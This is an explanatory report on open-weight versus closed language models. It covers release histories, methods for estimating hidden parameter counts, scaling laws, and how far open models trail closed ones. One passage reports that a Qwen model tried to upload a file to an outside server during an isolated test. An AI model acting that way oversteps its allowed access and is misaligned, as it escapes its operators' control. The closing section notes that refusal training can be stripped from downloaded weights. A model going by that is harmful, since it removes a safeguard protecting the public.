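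Gemini Nano is hard to classify as open or closed. Google has put it on some Android phones since late 2023. The weights are in the phone's storage, but apps can only send requests to the model through an interface that Google controls. The larger of the two original versions takes up about 1.6 GB at 4 bits per parameter. Apple has a similar arrangement on iPhones, with a model that it described in 2024 as having about 3 billion parameters.

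It makes sense to call these models closed, because neither company offers the weights for download or permits anyone to run them elsewhere. But a company can't guard a file on millions of devices as well as one in its own data centre. In 2024 hobbyists found Gemini Nano's weights in Google's Chrome browser, which can store a copy on the user's computer, and posted converted versions online. Someone would have to get into the servers that run GPT-6 Astra to copy it.

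### Why small models are often the open ones

Developers have often used a model's size to decide whether to publish it. When OpenAI announced GPT-2 in February 2019, it had trained four versions but published only the smallest, with 124 million parameters. It said people could use the larger ones to write misleading news articles, impersonate others online or automate spam. It published the 355-million-parameter version in May, the 774-million version in August and the full 1.5-billion version in November. In the summer of 2019, the smaller versions of GPT-2 were therefore open while the largest was still closed.

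OpenAI treated GPT-2's size as a measure of risk because it reasoned that larger versions write more convincing text. The delays gave it time to look for misuse and let researchers study the smaller versions first. By November it reported that it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. That doesn't show whether the caution was necessary, since the most capable version had been unavailable for most of that time. The delays also gave limited protection, because in August two computer science graduates from Brown University published their own model of the same size as the largest GPT-2, trained with about $50,000 worth of cloud computing.

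OpenAI didn't publish the weights of another language model for more than five years. It then released GPT-OSS-20B and GPT-OSS-120B in August 2025, according to EMARKETER's *OpenAI joins AWS ranks with new open-weight models*. OpenAI launched GPT-5 the same week but kept its weights closed.

Alibaba has alternated between open and closed releases. In spring 2026 it published the weights of Qwen3.6 models with 27 and 35 billion parameters but kept the more capable Qwen3.6-Plus closed. In August it launched Qwen3.8-Max, which has 2.4 trillion parameters (95 billion active), and said it would publish the weights the following week, according to Zhang (2026), in *Alibaba, MiniMax to open-source new AI models*. In November it kept Qwen4-Max closed, although that model has the same number of parameters as Qwen3.8-Max. Stan describes keeping it closed as a change from earlier Qwen flagships. The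 weights of Qwen3.8 27B and the 180-billion-parameter Qwen3.8-Flash-Next are public, and Alibaba says smaller versions of Qwen4 will be available soon, according to The Straits Times' *Alibaba unveils new flagship AI model in riposte to US rivals*.

Announcements don't reliably show which models people can download. Mozilla's ranking of the top ten models on 1 September 2026 has a separate label for those whose developers had promised the weights but not released them.

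A company that sells access to its best model can protect those sales by keeping the model closed. Publishing a smaller model loses it fewer sales and can attract developers, who are more likely to own a computer that can run it. Some companies make money in other ways. Amazon has published Ergo, which has 1.1 trillion parameters, while keeping its Nova models closed. Analysts cited by International Business Times expect the free model to increase demand for Amazon's chips and cloud services. The French company Mistral published Large 4, which has 1 trillion parameters, 52 billion of them active, in October 2026 (Stanciuc, 2026, *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model*).

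Models released with their data tend to be smaller than these. Apertus has 70 billion parameters, the largest Olmo 3 model has 32 billion, and SmolLM3, from Hugging Face, has 3 billion. Public institutions and nonprofits build many of these models, and they have less money for training than Moonshot or Amazon. Companies with bigger budgets also have more reasons to keep their data private, including competition and the risk of copyright lawsuits.

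### Why a developer cannot take back a release

A developer can publish a closed model's weights at any time, but it can't make the model closed again once they are public. Many developers therefore offer a model through an API before publishing its weights. Moonshot launched Kimi K3 on its own platform in mid-July 2026 and published the weights on 27 July. Mistral previewed Large 4 three weeks before it published the weights, and used the time to train the model further in response to customer feedback. Its score on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of coding tasks, rose from 28% to 41%. Those who downloaded the model in October got the improved version.

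Once the files are public, copies spread quickly. Kimi K3's weights come as 96 files of about 17 GB each, and another Hugging Face user already hosts a copy. On the day of the release, Willison counted seven companies offering K3 through OpenRouter, a marketplace for model access. Moonshot could delete its own download page, but it would have no technical means of removing these copies or any on private computers.

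A developer can't recall a model's weights once other people have copied them. In 2023, Meta gave the weights of its first LLaMA models to researchers who applied for access, and about a week after the announcement someone posted them on the forum 4chan as a file-sharing link. Meta sent takedown requests to websites, but the copies kept circulating. By contrast, OpenAI removed GPT-4o, a closed model, from ChatGPT for all users at once when it launched GPT-5 in August 2025. After complaints, it brought the model back for paying users within days.

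The same problem affects corrections. Stan reports that in October 2026 the Canadian AI company Cohere said Qwen3.8-Flash-Next had tried to upload a file to a server in Beijing during a test in an isolated environment. If Alibaba trains a version that doesn't do this, it can publish the new weights and ask people to switch, but it can't update the copies they already have. The provider of a closed model can make the change on its own servers for every customer.

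New licence terms don't apply to old copies either. Moonshot's condition on selling access covers K3, but a company with K2's weights can keep hosting that model under the 2025 terms.

This permanence is often a reason customers choose an open-weight model. In its launch post for Ergo, Amazon (2026) reports that customers feel in control of their AI when they can run a model on their own hardware and adapt it with their own data. A company that has built its software on Qwen3.8 27B can keep using it even if Alibaba never publishes another model.

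## How large are the closed models?

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google don't disclose how many parameters their main models have, and outsiders' estimates vary widely. In 2026, versions of the same test produced three estimates for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 within a few months of each other: 9.7 trillion, 1.5 trillion and 4.7 trillion parameters.

### Why developers keep the number private

OpenAI published the sizes of GPT-2 and GPT-3. GPT-4, released in March 2023, was the first model whose parameter count the company withheld, according to The Decoder's *Large language models aren't so large anymore, AI analysts estimate*. In its technical report on GPT-4, OpenAI cited competition and the safety implications of large models as its reasons. That April its chief executive, Sam Altman, compared the race for more parameters to chipmakers' race for higher clock speeds, which had gradually ended.

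Secrecy about size also hides costs. Nikolić (2026), in *Inferring the Size of Large Language Models From Popular Text Memorization*, points out that the parameter count largely determines what a model costs to serve, so customers can compare price with cost if the developer publishes the count. Anyone can do this for Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose size is public, but nobody outside OpenAI can do it for GPT-6 Astra. When a closed model beats an open-weight one, researchers also can't tell whether it had better training or just more parameters.

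### What companies have disclosed

Parameter counts are public for a few closed models, such as Alibaba's Qwen4-Max. According to Thompson (2026), an analyst who keeps a public table of model sizes, Elon Musk, who runs xAI, said in November 2025 that the company's Grok-5 has 6 trillion parameters and that Grok-3 and Grok-4 share a 3-trillion-parameter base.

A later version isn't always larger. Tech Times' *Musk's Big AI Week* (2026) reports that in June 2026 xAI said Grok V9-Medium had finished training at 1.5 trillion parameters, about three times the size of the model then in service. The model in service therefore had roughly 0.5 trillion parameters, a sixth as many as Grok-4.

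Outsiders can't check a company's statements about its own products, but these are still the best test available for estimates of closed models. Thompson had put both Grok-3 and Grok-4 at 3 trillion parameters before Musk spoke. He counts this as two correct estimates, but it is closer to one, because xAI had already said that Grok-4 was a further-trained version of Grok-3. Thompson's margins are also wide. An entry of 2 trillion means anything from 1 to 3 trillion, or up to 4 trillion on a looser reading. Some entries draw on private conversations with the labs, so other people can't fully reproduce them.

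### Estimating size from price and speed

Active parameters limit a model's speed, so a known speed in turn limits how many active parameters the model can have:

active parameters ≤ memory speed ÷ (tokens per second × bytes per parameter)

The speed at which a model is served rules out few sizes unless one knows the hardware. In late 2024 OpenAI served GPT-4o at 100 to 150 tokens per second. An H200 GPU reads 4.8 TB per second, so at 100 tokens per second it can read 48 GB per token, or 48 billion parameters at one byte each. But OpenAI could have split the model across eight GPUs, which raises the limit to 384 billion parameters, and stored it at 4 bits per parameter, which raises it to 768 billion. Speculative decoding would raise it further.

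Price narrows the range of plausible sizes. In *Frontier language models have become much smaller*, Erdil (2024), then at the research group Epoch AI, estimated GPT-4o's size starting from its price of $10 per million output tokens, against $60 for the original GPT-4. Erdil assumed that an hour on an H200 GPU costs $3 and used an Epoch model to calculate the speed and cost of running scaled-down copies of GPT-4. GPT-4o's speed and price were consistent with a copy about an eighth the size of GPT-4, or around 200 billion parameters. Erdil warned that this estimate could easily be off by a factor of two.

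That margin may be too narrow, because the estimate depends on several numbers that OpenAI has never confirmed. Erdil assumed that GPT-4 had 1.8 trillion parameters. If it had half that many, an eighth of its size would be about 110 billion.

Size estimates depend even more on the assumed profit margin. Claude 3.5 Sonnet cost $15 per million output tokens and ran at about 60 tokens per second. Erdil thought that a very well-optimised server might run even the original GPT-4 at that speed and price without losing money. The guess that Sonnet has about 400 billion parameters, less than a quarter of GPT-4's supposed size, rests largely on the assumption that Anthropic charges well above cost.

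Price and speed also depend mainly on active parameters, while the figures people quote are usually totals. If someone correctly estimated that a model has 50 billion active parameters, its total would be about 600 billion with the same ratio of total to active parameters as Qwen3.6 35B A3B, but about 1.7 trillion with the ratio of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. Erdil avoided this problem by assuming that GPT-4o had the same ratio as GPT-4, which outsiders can't check either.

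*Black-Box Inference of LLM Architectural Properties with Restrictive API Access* (2026) describes a more direct method, NightVision, which uses response times and the token probabilities that some APIs return. A model uses its output table to calculate every score from one vector, so if the vector has 4,096 numbers, the scores can vary in only 4,096 independent ways. Enough probabilities therefore reveal the vector's length, one of the settings that determine the parameter count. The researchers tested NightVision on 32 open-weight models, the largest with 30 billion parameters. Many providers of closed models don't return the probabilities it needs.

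### Estimating size from what a model knows

A model can calculate a sum it has never seen, but it can only know an obscure fact, such as the year a small museum opened, if that fact is stored in its parameters. Researchers' estimates of how much factual information a parameter can store range from about 2 to 3.6 bits, so a model that knows a great many obscure facts must have a great many parameters.

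Li (2026), of the startup Pine AI, built a test on this idea in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*. The test has 1,400 questions in seven tiers of 200, from common knowledge to extreme obscurity. The first tier includes a question about the capital of Norway, and the seventh includes one about which country Tadekho Hill is in (Canada). Most of the harder questions come from Wikidata, a public database, or are about the work of a particular computer scientist.

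Six models of increasing size define the tiers. A question belongs to the fourth tier, for example, if Qwen3-235B answers it correctly and Qwen3-32B doesn't. The seventh tier holds questions that none of the six got right.

In the first version, from April 2026, a correct answer scored 1, a refusal 0 and a wrong answer −1. Li averaged the scores within each tier and then across the seven tiers. Plotted against size for 89 open-weight models with known parameter counts, the results lay close to a straight line:

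score = 0.132 + 0.147 × log₁₀(parameters in billions)

Each tenfold increase in size added 14.7 points. The line accounted for 92% of the variation in scores. To size a closed model, Li gave it the test and ran the formula backwards:

parameters in billions = 10^((score − 0.132) ÷ 0.147)

GPT-5.5 scored 71.9%. Subtracting 0.132 from 0.719 and dividing by 0.147 gives 3.99, which corresponds to 10^3.99 billion, or about 9.8 trillion, parameters. Li calculated 9.7 trillion from unrounded numbers.

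Estimating a model's size from its score magnifies small errors. A five-point difference in score changes the exponent by 0.05 ÷ 0.147 = 0.34, which changes the size estimate by a factor of 10^0.34, or 2.2. With a score of 66.9%, the estimate for GPT-5.5 would have been 4.5 trillion parameters. A model could lose those five points by guessing wrongly on 70 of the 1,400 questions instead of declining to answer. The GPT-5.5 estimate also depends on the line staying straight up to six times the size of the largest open-weight model on it, which had 1.6 trillion parameters.

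### How the first estimates fell apart

Two outside researchers, whom Li thanks by their usernames, Sturb and LawrenceC, reran the code and found two serious problems.

The first discrepancy was in the scoring. In the paper, a tier's score could fall below zero, but the code raised every negative score to zero. Small models gained the most from this because they guess a lot on hard questions. Their higher scores lifted the lower end of the line relating score to size. This made the line flatter, so the same gap in score corresponded to a bigger gap in size.

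The second problem was flawed questions. The researchers flagged 131 of the 1,400, about 9%, as ambiguous or wrong, mostly in the harder tiers. Some named a scientist who shares a name with several others. One asked when Oxford University was founded, which has no agreed answer.

After they fixed both problems, the estimate for GPT-5.5 fell from 9.7 trillion parameters to about 1.5 trillion, and the estimate for Gemini 3.1 Pro fell from 41 trillion to 4.7 trillion. They did not claim that 1.5 trillion was GPT-5.5's true size. The corrected line fitted the open-weight models less well than the original, and its 90% range ran from about a sixth of each estimate to nearly six times it. For Kimi K2.5, which has about 1 trillion parameters, the original method gave 3.1 trillion and the corrected one gave 0.7 trillion.

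Keeping the floor at zero is defensible, since any scoring rule is somewhat arbitrary and this one predicted the sizes of open-weight models better. But those models only went up to 1.6 trillion parameters, so the fit doesn't show which rule works best for larger ones. In a public reply, Li reported that estimates for GPT-5.5 ranged from 1.9 to 10.4 trillion parameters across twelve combinations of scoring rules and calibration models. Li said that AI agents had helped produce the paper, code and data in about four days with no review, and agreed that the method could not yet reliably size closed models.

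### The revised estimates

In a revised version of the paper, Li scores a wrong answer as zero, the same as a refusal, so no tier's score can be negative and the floor makes no difference. Li also dropped 89 faulty questions and calibrated the line on 93 open-weight models. The slope is now 15.9 points per tenfold increase in size, and each estimate has a 90% range from about a third of the estimate to three times it.

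| Model | First version | Outside researchers' correction | Revised version |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 9.7 (3.2–28.7) | 1.5 (0.3–8.3) | 4.7 (1.5–15.1) |
| GPT-5 | 4.1 (1.4–12.1) | 1.3 (0.2–7.6) | 2.0 (0.6–6.3) |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 4.0 (1.4–12.0) | 1.1 (0.2–6.5) | 0.7 (0.2–2.4) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.7 (0.6–5.1) | 0.7 (0.1–3.8) | 0.8 (0.2–2.5) |

All figures are in trillions of parameters, with 90% ranges in brackets. The revised range for GPT-5.5 runs from about half the size of Kimi K3.1 Pro to more than five times its size.

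The revised method does reasonably well on models whose size is known from elsewhere. It gives 2.1 trillion parameters for Grok-3 and 2.0 trillion for Grok-4, about two-thirds of Musk's figure. It gives about 1 trillion for GLM-5.2, which has 744 billion and was not used to fit the line. When Li predicted the size of each calibration model from the others, 72% of the predictions were within a factor of two.

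Some of the estimates are far off, though. The test put Nemotron-70B at about 490 billion parameters and Llama 4 Scout, which has 109 billion, at about 18 billion, so ranking the two by the test would get their order wrong.

Refusals cause much of the difficulty in estimating the size of closed models. With extended reasoning off, the test puts Claude Opus 4.6 at about 1.3 trillion parameters, Opus 4.7 at 538 billion and Opus 4.8 at 236 billion. Li doesn't think Anthropic's models shrank that fast. The later ones refuse to answer far more often, and the test counts a refusal as not knowing. If a wrong answer loses two points, the estimate for Opus 4.7 rises to 1.5 trillion, while the estimate for GPT-4.1, which rarely refuses, falls from 2.2 to 1.3 trillion. Both scoring rules fit the open-weight models about equally well, so the fit doesn't show which one to use.

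The revision also removed some apparent agreement between methods. Thompson had listed Claude Opus 4.6 at about 5 trillion and called Li's original 5.3 trillion a match. Li's revised figure is 1.6 trillion, even with extended reasoning enabled.

### Lower bounds from famous books

Nikolić estimated model size by testing memory of famous texts instead of obscure facts. He gave each model short fragments of 37 widely copied works, such as *Hamlet* and *Alice in Wonderland*, and checked how often it predicted the next word. Nearly every developer trains on these texts, so differences in recall should mostly reflect size. For 19 dense open-weight models, every size estimate was within a factor of two of the true size.

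The method works much worse on mixtures of experts, so for those Nikolić gives only a minimum size. All 16 minimums for open-weight mixtures were correct, but some were far too low to be useful. The minimum for Xiaomi's MiMo-V2-Pro was 111 billion parameters, though the model has 1 trillion.

Nikolić argues that a mixture-of-experts model can't recall more than a dense model with the same total number of parameters, so the estimate should never be too high. But the estimate for WizardLM-2, which has 176 billion parameters, was 302 billion. The published minimum was correct only because Nikolić halves each estimate as a precaution.

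Nikolić estimates that Claude Opus 4.6 has at least 433 billion parameters and GPT-5.4 at least 111 billion. Li's revised estimates for both are well above these minimums. The largest dense model available for comparison had 405 billion parameters, so the method has little power to show that a model is much larger than that.

### What the knowledge tests do show

Two of Li's findings held up when the outside researchers tested them. The first is that total parameters predict the factual recall of mixture-of-experts models better than active parameters do. In the revised paper, total parameters account for 67% of the variation in scores among 41 such models, while active parameters account for 41%. This makes sense if the facts are spread across all the experts, including those that any one token doesn't use.

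The real advantage is probably smaller than those percentages suggest, because most of the models have between 10 and 40 billion active parameters, and a narrow range makes any relationship look weaker. In the first version, the typical error in predicting a model's size was a factor of 1.49 using total parameters and 1.69 using active ones. Still, knowledge tests mainly reflect the total count, while price and speed mainly reflect the active count, so the two methods can give different answers for the same model without either being wrong.

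Second, factual recall at a given size has barely improved over time. Li compared 100 open-weight models released between September 2023 and June 2026. At a fixed size, scores rose by 0.13 points a month, too little to distinguish from zero. The outside researchers repeated the analysis with controls for developer and model family, and the trend stayed close to zero. Earlier research had proposed a "Densing Law", which says that capability per parameter doubles about every three and a half months. If that applied to factual recall, scores would have risen by about 1.3 points a month.

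Small models have become much better at reasoning over the same period, so a reasoning benchmark that matched scores to sizes in 2023 would badly overestimate the size of a 2026 model. A test of obscure facts doesn't go out of date in this way. It is weakest for the largest models, where the revised line was based on only two sizes of open-weight model, 1 trillion and 1.6 trillion parameters. Researchers can now test the line against Kimi K3, a much larger model whose size is known to be 2.8 trillion parameters.

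## How well do size and openness predict what a model can do?

Size predicts ability fairly well among models that one developer released at about the same time, but poorly across developers or years. Openness matters mainly among the most capable models, where the best open-weight model trails the best closed one by some months. Many other closed models are weaker than the best open-weight ones.

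### The scaling laws of 2020 and 2022

In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI trained language models of many sizes and measured their loss, which falls as a model gives higher probability to the actual next token. Loss fell along a smooth curve as they added parameters, training text or compute, so a developer could train a few small models and forecast the loss of a much larger one. They also concluded that most extra compute should go into more parameters rather than more text. GPT-3, released a few months later, was trained on about 300 billion tokens, fewer than two per parameter.

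DeepMind revised that advice in 2022. Its researchers trained over 400 models, with 70 million to 16 billion parameters, on 5 to 500 billion tokens, according to *Condensing Law of Security Information* (2026). They fitted the results to one formula:

loss = E + A ÷ N^α + B ÷ D^β

DeepMind modeled loss as L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β, where N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens, and E is the loss that no model can remove because language is partly unpredictable. The fitted values were E = 1.69, A = 406.4, α = 0.34, B = 410.7 and β = 0.28. Ten times as many parameters cuts the second term by a little over half, and only more training text reduces the third.

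The table applies the formula to DeepMind's Gopher, to the smaller Chinchilla, which DeepMind trained with roughly the same compute, and to Qwen3-8B.

| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | Size term | Data term | Predicted loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gopher | 280 billion | 300 billion | 0.05 | 0.25 | 1.99 |
| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 0.08 | 0.16 | 1.94 |
| Qwen3-8B | 8.2 billion | 36 trillion | 0.17 | 0.07 | 1.93 |

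Chinchilla did beat Gopher with a quarter of the parameters. DeepMind concluded that training on about 20 tokens per parameter gives the lowest loss for a fixed amount of training compute. The loss in the Qwen3-8B row is a rough estimate, because 36 trillion tokens is far outside the range DeepMind tested, but the formula still predicts a slightly lower loss for it than for a model more than eight times its size. Size was a good guide to ability only while developers trained models on similar amounts of text.

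### Why size predicts less than it did

Developers now train models on much more text per parameter. Among open-weight models, training tokens per active parameter have grown by a factor of 3.1 each year since 2022, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*. By August 2025, recent models had about 20 times DeepMind's ratio, or roughly 400 tokens per parameter, and Qwen3-8B had about 4,400. DeepMind's ratio does not account for the cost of running the model. A company with millions of users can save money by training a small model for longer, because it pays for training only once but pays to run the model on every request.

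Distillation can make a model more capable without adding parameters. In January 2025, DeepSeek trained Qwen2.5 32B further on the output of its own, much larger R1 model. The smaller model's score on GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science questions, rose from 47% to 62%, according to figures collected by Epoch AI.

In reinforcement learning, which doesn't need a teacher, the developer gives the model problems with checkable answers, such as programming tasks, lets it make many attempts, and adjusts the parameters so that successful attempts become more likely. Further training of this and other kinds helps even very large models. In *JFinBench* (2026), a test built from Japanese finance exams, Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 3.5 points higher than Kimi K3, which has the same number of parameters but less training.

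Developers also train models to write out long chains of reasoning before answering. Epoch AI combines scores from many benchmarks into one number, the Epoch Capabilities Index. In its October 2025 figures, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 138.0 without extended reasoning and 142.4 with up to 32,000 tokens of it. Llama 3.1 405B scored 128.1, and the 70B version scored 125.7. Extended reasoning added nearly twice as many points as an almost sixfold increase in size, though the two gains come from different parts of the scale. According to Epoch AI, the best score has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 for models without reasoning.

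However, a small model that writes 20,000 tokens of reasoning before answering can do more computation than a large model that answers immediately.

### The densing law

Xiao, Cai and colleagues (2024), in *Densing Law of LLMs*, tried to put a rate on these improvements. They work at Tsinghua University and the company ModelBest. They defined a model's capability density as:

density = effective parameters ÷ actual parameters

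A model's effective parameter count is the number of parameters a reference model would need to get the same score. If a 7-billion-parameter model scores as well as a 14-billion-parameter reference model, its density, the ratio of effective to actual parameters, is 2.

To find the effective number, the team trained six small reference models, with 5 million to 828 million parameters, and fitted a curve that predicts loss on the test questions from a model's size and the amount of text it was trained on. They used a separate set of well-trained models to link loss to test scores. They could then convert any model's score to a loss and find the size at which a reference model trained on 1 trillion tokens would have that loss.

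They did this for 29 open-weight base models released since Meta's first LLaMA in February 2023, using five benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and coding. The first LLaMA had a density below 0.1, while Google's Gemma 2 9B and the team's own MiniCPM-3-4B reached about 3. The logarithm of the highest density so far rose by about 0.0073 a day, so the density doubled every ln 2 ÷ 0.0073 = 95 days. The journal version covers 51 models and found that density doubled every 3.5 months between February 2023 and April 2025, according to Tsinghua University's *Sun Maosong's team proposes "Densing Law"*. At that rate, density grows almost 11-fold in a year.

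Several things make the exact rate doubtful:

- The largest reference model had under 1 billion parameters, so the effective size of any bigger model is an extrapolation.
- The line follows only the record holders. Most of the pruned or distilled models that the team checked had a lower density than the larger models they came from.
- Some developers include material resembling the benchmarks in their training data, which inflates density. Xiao and colleagues acknowledge this and couldn't correct for it.
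- The study leaves out fine-tuned models and long reasoning. The team suggests that a future version should count the arithmetic used per answer instead of parameters.

A density measure also ignores the compute used in training, so a developer who trains a small model for ten times as long gets credit for a denser model even though it took ten times the compute. Epoch AI measured training compute instead and estimated that the amount needed to reach a given capability falls about sixfold each year, well short of the elevenfold yearly gain implied by a 3.5-month doubling time. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) found that the best scores for a given amount of training compute stayed fairly stable on most of the tasks studied, although mathematics kept improving. Li found that factual recall at a fixed model size has hardly improved. A planner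 who relied on a 3.5-month doubling time for every kind of task would expect too much.

### Size and scores in November 2026

In late November 2026, Artificial Analysis listed these scores on version 5.0.2 of its Intelligence Index. The index combines nine tests, many of which ask a model to complete long office, coding or scientific tasks.

| Model | Total parameters | Active parameters | Score |
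|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 2.8 trillion | 104 billion | 47 |
| Tencent Hy4 | 774 billion | 50 billion | 35 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 552 billion | 16 billion | 32 |
| GLM-5.3 | 753 billion | 40 billion | 32 |
| Inkling 2 Small | 594 billion | 17 billion | 31 |
| MiMo-V2.6-Pro | 1 trillion | 42 billion | 30 |
| Ling 3.1 Flash | 560 billion | 25 billion | 30 |
| Mistral Large 4 | 1.1 trillion | 52 billion | 26 |
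| Qwen3.8 27B | 27 billion | 27 billion | 20 |
| K2 Horizon 375B | 375 billion | 23 billion | 18 |
| Beam 1.0 | 501 billion | 23 billion | 18 |
| Nemotron 3.5 Super VL | 120 billion | 12 billion | 14 |

Across all twelve models, the correlation between score and the logarithm of total parameters is 0.72, where 1 is a perfect straight line. Size therefore accounts for about half of the variation in scores. Most of this relationship comes from the smallest and largest models. Among the eight models with between 500 billion and 1.1 trillion parameters, the correlation is only about 0.2. Inkling 2 Small and Beam 1.0 are close in size, but their scores differ by 13 points. Mistral Large 4 is the second-largest model in the table and ranks eighth by score.

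Qwen3.8 27B beats two models with 14 and 19 times as many total parameters. It uses 27 billion active parameters per token, while the other two use 23 billion each, which makes the result less surprising. But DeepSeek V4.1 Flash uses fewer active parameters than Qwen and scores 12 points more, so active parameters don't explain the whole table either.

The table has only one model per developer, so it can't show how size affects scores within a family, but Epoch AI's figures can. Llama 3.1 scored 118.4 with 8 billion parameters, 125.7 with 70 billion and 128.1 with 405 billion. In the May 2026 figures, GPT-5 nano scored 141.0, GPT-5 mini 145.6 and the full GPT-5 150.0. This advantage disappears quickly as newer models come out. Gemma 2 9B, from June 2024, scored 119.5, while the larger Llama 2 70B, from July 2023, scored 113.1. In *CogToM* (2026), a benchmark that tests whether models can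 work out what people think and feel, larger models also did better within a family and release period, but Qwen2.5-7B beat the older, larger Llama-2-13B and Mixtral 8x7B.

Comparisons across developers give mixed results. In JFinBench, the correlation between score and total parameters was 0.82 across nine open-weight models, perhaps because finance exams depend heavily on stored knowledge. Even so, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash beat three models with about twice its parameters. *The LALA Benchmark* (2026), a human-graded test of literary and linguistic analysis, found no statistically significant link between size and score among 14 open-weight models, though a moderate link could easily go undetected in so small a sample. The link became significant when the researchers added three closed models, but the sizes of those models were estimates.

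Kimi K3.1 Pro is both the largest model and the best by 12 points. That fits the idea that size still matters most for the hardest tasks, but one model can't prove it. Extra training also helped K3.1 Pro, and a developer that can afford to train a model with 2.8 trillion parameters can usually afford more data and reinforcement learning too.

### How far open-weight models lag behind

Lag is hard to measure because models rarely get exactly the same score. For its May 2026 estimate, Epoch AI took each day from 1 January to 28 May, identified the best open-weight model released by that day, and looked for the last date on which the best model of any kind wasn't significantly better.

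To decide what counted as significantly better, Epoch AI recalculated the index many times from random resamples of the benchmark scores, and counted the open-weight model as having caught up if it scored higher in at least 5% of the resamples. The average lag was four months, and the average gap was 8 points, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

This test is lenient, since an open-weight model can pass it while probably still being worse than the closed one. When Epoch AI required the open-weight model to score higher, the lag grew to six months. A rough check supports the longer figure, because the best closed models gain 14 points a year and so take about seven months to gain 8 points.

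In October 2025, Epoch AI estimated that open models had lagged behind the best closed models by an average of 3.5 months since January 2023, with a 90% range of 1.1 to 5.3 months. The later estimate of four months doesn't show that the gap widened, because it falls inside that range and the two estimates used somewhat different methods. The lag has also changed a lot over time. Llama 3.1 405B was level with the best closed model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, until OpenAI released o1-mini in September 2024.

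Other measures give similar figures for 2026. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) used Artificial Analysis's scores to match each record-setting open-weight model with the first closed model to score as high. GLM-5.2 was 3.4 months behind GPT-5.4, and the widest gap was 9.8 months, between DeepSeek V3 and Claude 3 Opus. SemiAnalysis, using other benchmarks, matched DeepSeek V3 with GPT-4o, which is about seven months older. The choice of benchmarks can therefore change a single model's measured lag by almost three months.

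Mozilla estimated in September 2026 that open-weight models were 4.4 months behind closed ones, using data from the research group METR on the length of tasks that models can complete with a 50% success rate. By that estimate, closed models could handle tasks about 1.7 times as long as open-weight models. Epoch AI hasn't published a newer figure for general ability than May's, but its narrower tests since then have found longer lags of about seven months for reasoning about furniture assembly and six to seven months for cyber skills. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* puts the lag at less than a year.

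The gap between open and closed models also depends on the task. Mozilla reports that Kimi K3 scored 88.3 on Terminal-Bench 2.1, close to the 88.8 scored by OpenAI's closed GPT-5.6 Sol. On professional knowledge work, Anthropic's closed Claude Fable 5 led K3 by 92 Elo points, which means graders would prefer its work about 63% of the time. Most of these results come from the companies that sell the models, so the scores may overstate what the models can do.

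A given closed model is not necessarily better than a given open one. In Epoch AI's May 2026 figures, the open-weight Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6, ahead of two closed models, GPT-5.4 mini at 148.7 and Claude Haiku 4.5 at 143.1. According to Mozilla, the top four models on Artificial Analysis's index on 1 September were closed and the next four were open-weight.

### How soon the best performance reaches a home computer

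The best open-weight models need a server, so Epoch AI separately estimated the lag for models that fit on one gaming graphics card. Its August 2025 study used NVIDIA's RTX 5090, which cost under $2,500 and has 32 GB of memory. Epoch AI calculated that the card could hold a model of about 40 billion parameters with 4-bit weights, leaving room for a short conversation and some overhead.

Epoch AI then fitted one trend line to the best models under that limit and another to the best models of any size, and measured the average lag between them. It was 6.3 months on Artificial Analysis's index, 7.3 and 7.4 months on two question-answering tests, and 12.4 months on LMArena, a site where people vote for the better of two answers. For example, a version of Qwen3 30B-A3B from July 2025 scored 53 on the version of the index then in use, one point above OpenAI's o1 from December 2024.

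The longer lag on LMArena may be more realistic. Epoch AI warns that developers are more likely to tune small models for particular benchmarks, so the lag in everyday use could be longer. The memory calculation also assumes conversations of about 8,000 tokens, while reasoning models can write 20,000 tokens in one answer. However, including models that only partly fit on the card, which Epoch AI left out, would have shortened the lag a little.

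More recent results depend heavily on the choice of test. In August 2026, Willison noted that Qwen3.8 27B, which fits on a gaming card at 4 bits, scored 52 on Artificial Analysis's index, one point behind GLM-5.2. GLM-5.2 roughly matched GPT-5.4, which came out in March, so Qwen3.8 27B was around half a year behind the closed models. On the harder version of the index in November, it was 12 points behind GLM-5.3 and 27 behind Kimi K3.1 Pro. Models that run on a home computer have nearly caught up with larger ones on the older tests, but not on long, complicated tasks.

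### Why the true gap may be larger

Epoch AI gives two reasons why its lag estimates may be too short. Open-weight models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, whose questions developers can't see, probably because their developers tune them harder for public ones. The leading closed labs also sometimes withhold their best models for safety, commercial or competitive reasons, and a model without enough public scores doesn't get an index score. Epoch AI's table lists Google DeepMind's AI Co-Mathematician as unreleased, with no score.

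The gap between open and closed models can also look larger than it is. Epoch AI thought it did in October 2025, because it didn't yet have enough results for new open-weight models such as GPT-OSS-120B. Developers of open-weight models have unreleased models too. But closed labs have more reason to hold back a very capable model, and they start from a higher level, so leaving out unreleased models probably understates the gap.

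The measured lag between closed and open-weight models starts when the closed model is released. That suits a company choosing a model, since it can only buy what is on sale. A government may instead want to know how long it has between a lab building a dangerous capability and anyone being able to download it. If a lab keeps a model to itself for three months before releasing it, and an open-weight model matches it four months after release, the measured lag is four months but the government has seven.

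## Does releasing the weights make misuse easier?

Releasing a model's weights permanently removes most of the controls its developer could use against misuse. The resulting harm depends on what attackers can already do with closed models and ordinary tools. The evidence is best for hacking, where the leading open-weight models are roughly four to seven months behind the leading closed ones and criminals use both. Almost nobody has compared open and closed models in biology.

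### What a closed provider can do that an open one cannot

A closed provider can filter requests and can update or withdraw a model for everyone at once. It can also log what people ask, look for signs of an attack and close the accounts of those who misuse the model. Anthropic, for example, disrupted a cyber espionage campaign in November 2025.

None of this works on a copy that runs on someone else's machine. In July 2026 the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) published *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a comparison of open and closed models. It explains that the developer of an open-weight model has to rely on methods such as refusal training, which teaches the model to decline harmful requests, and that people with the weights can often undo this easily.

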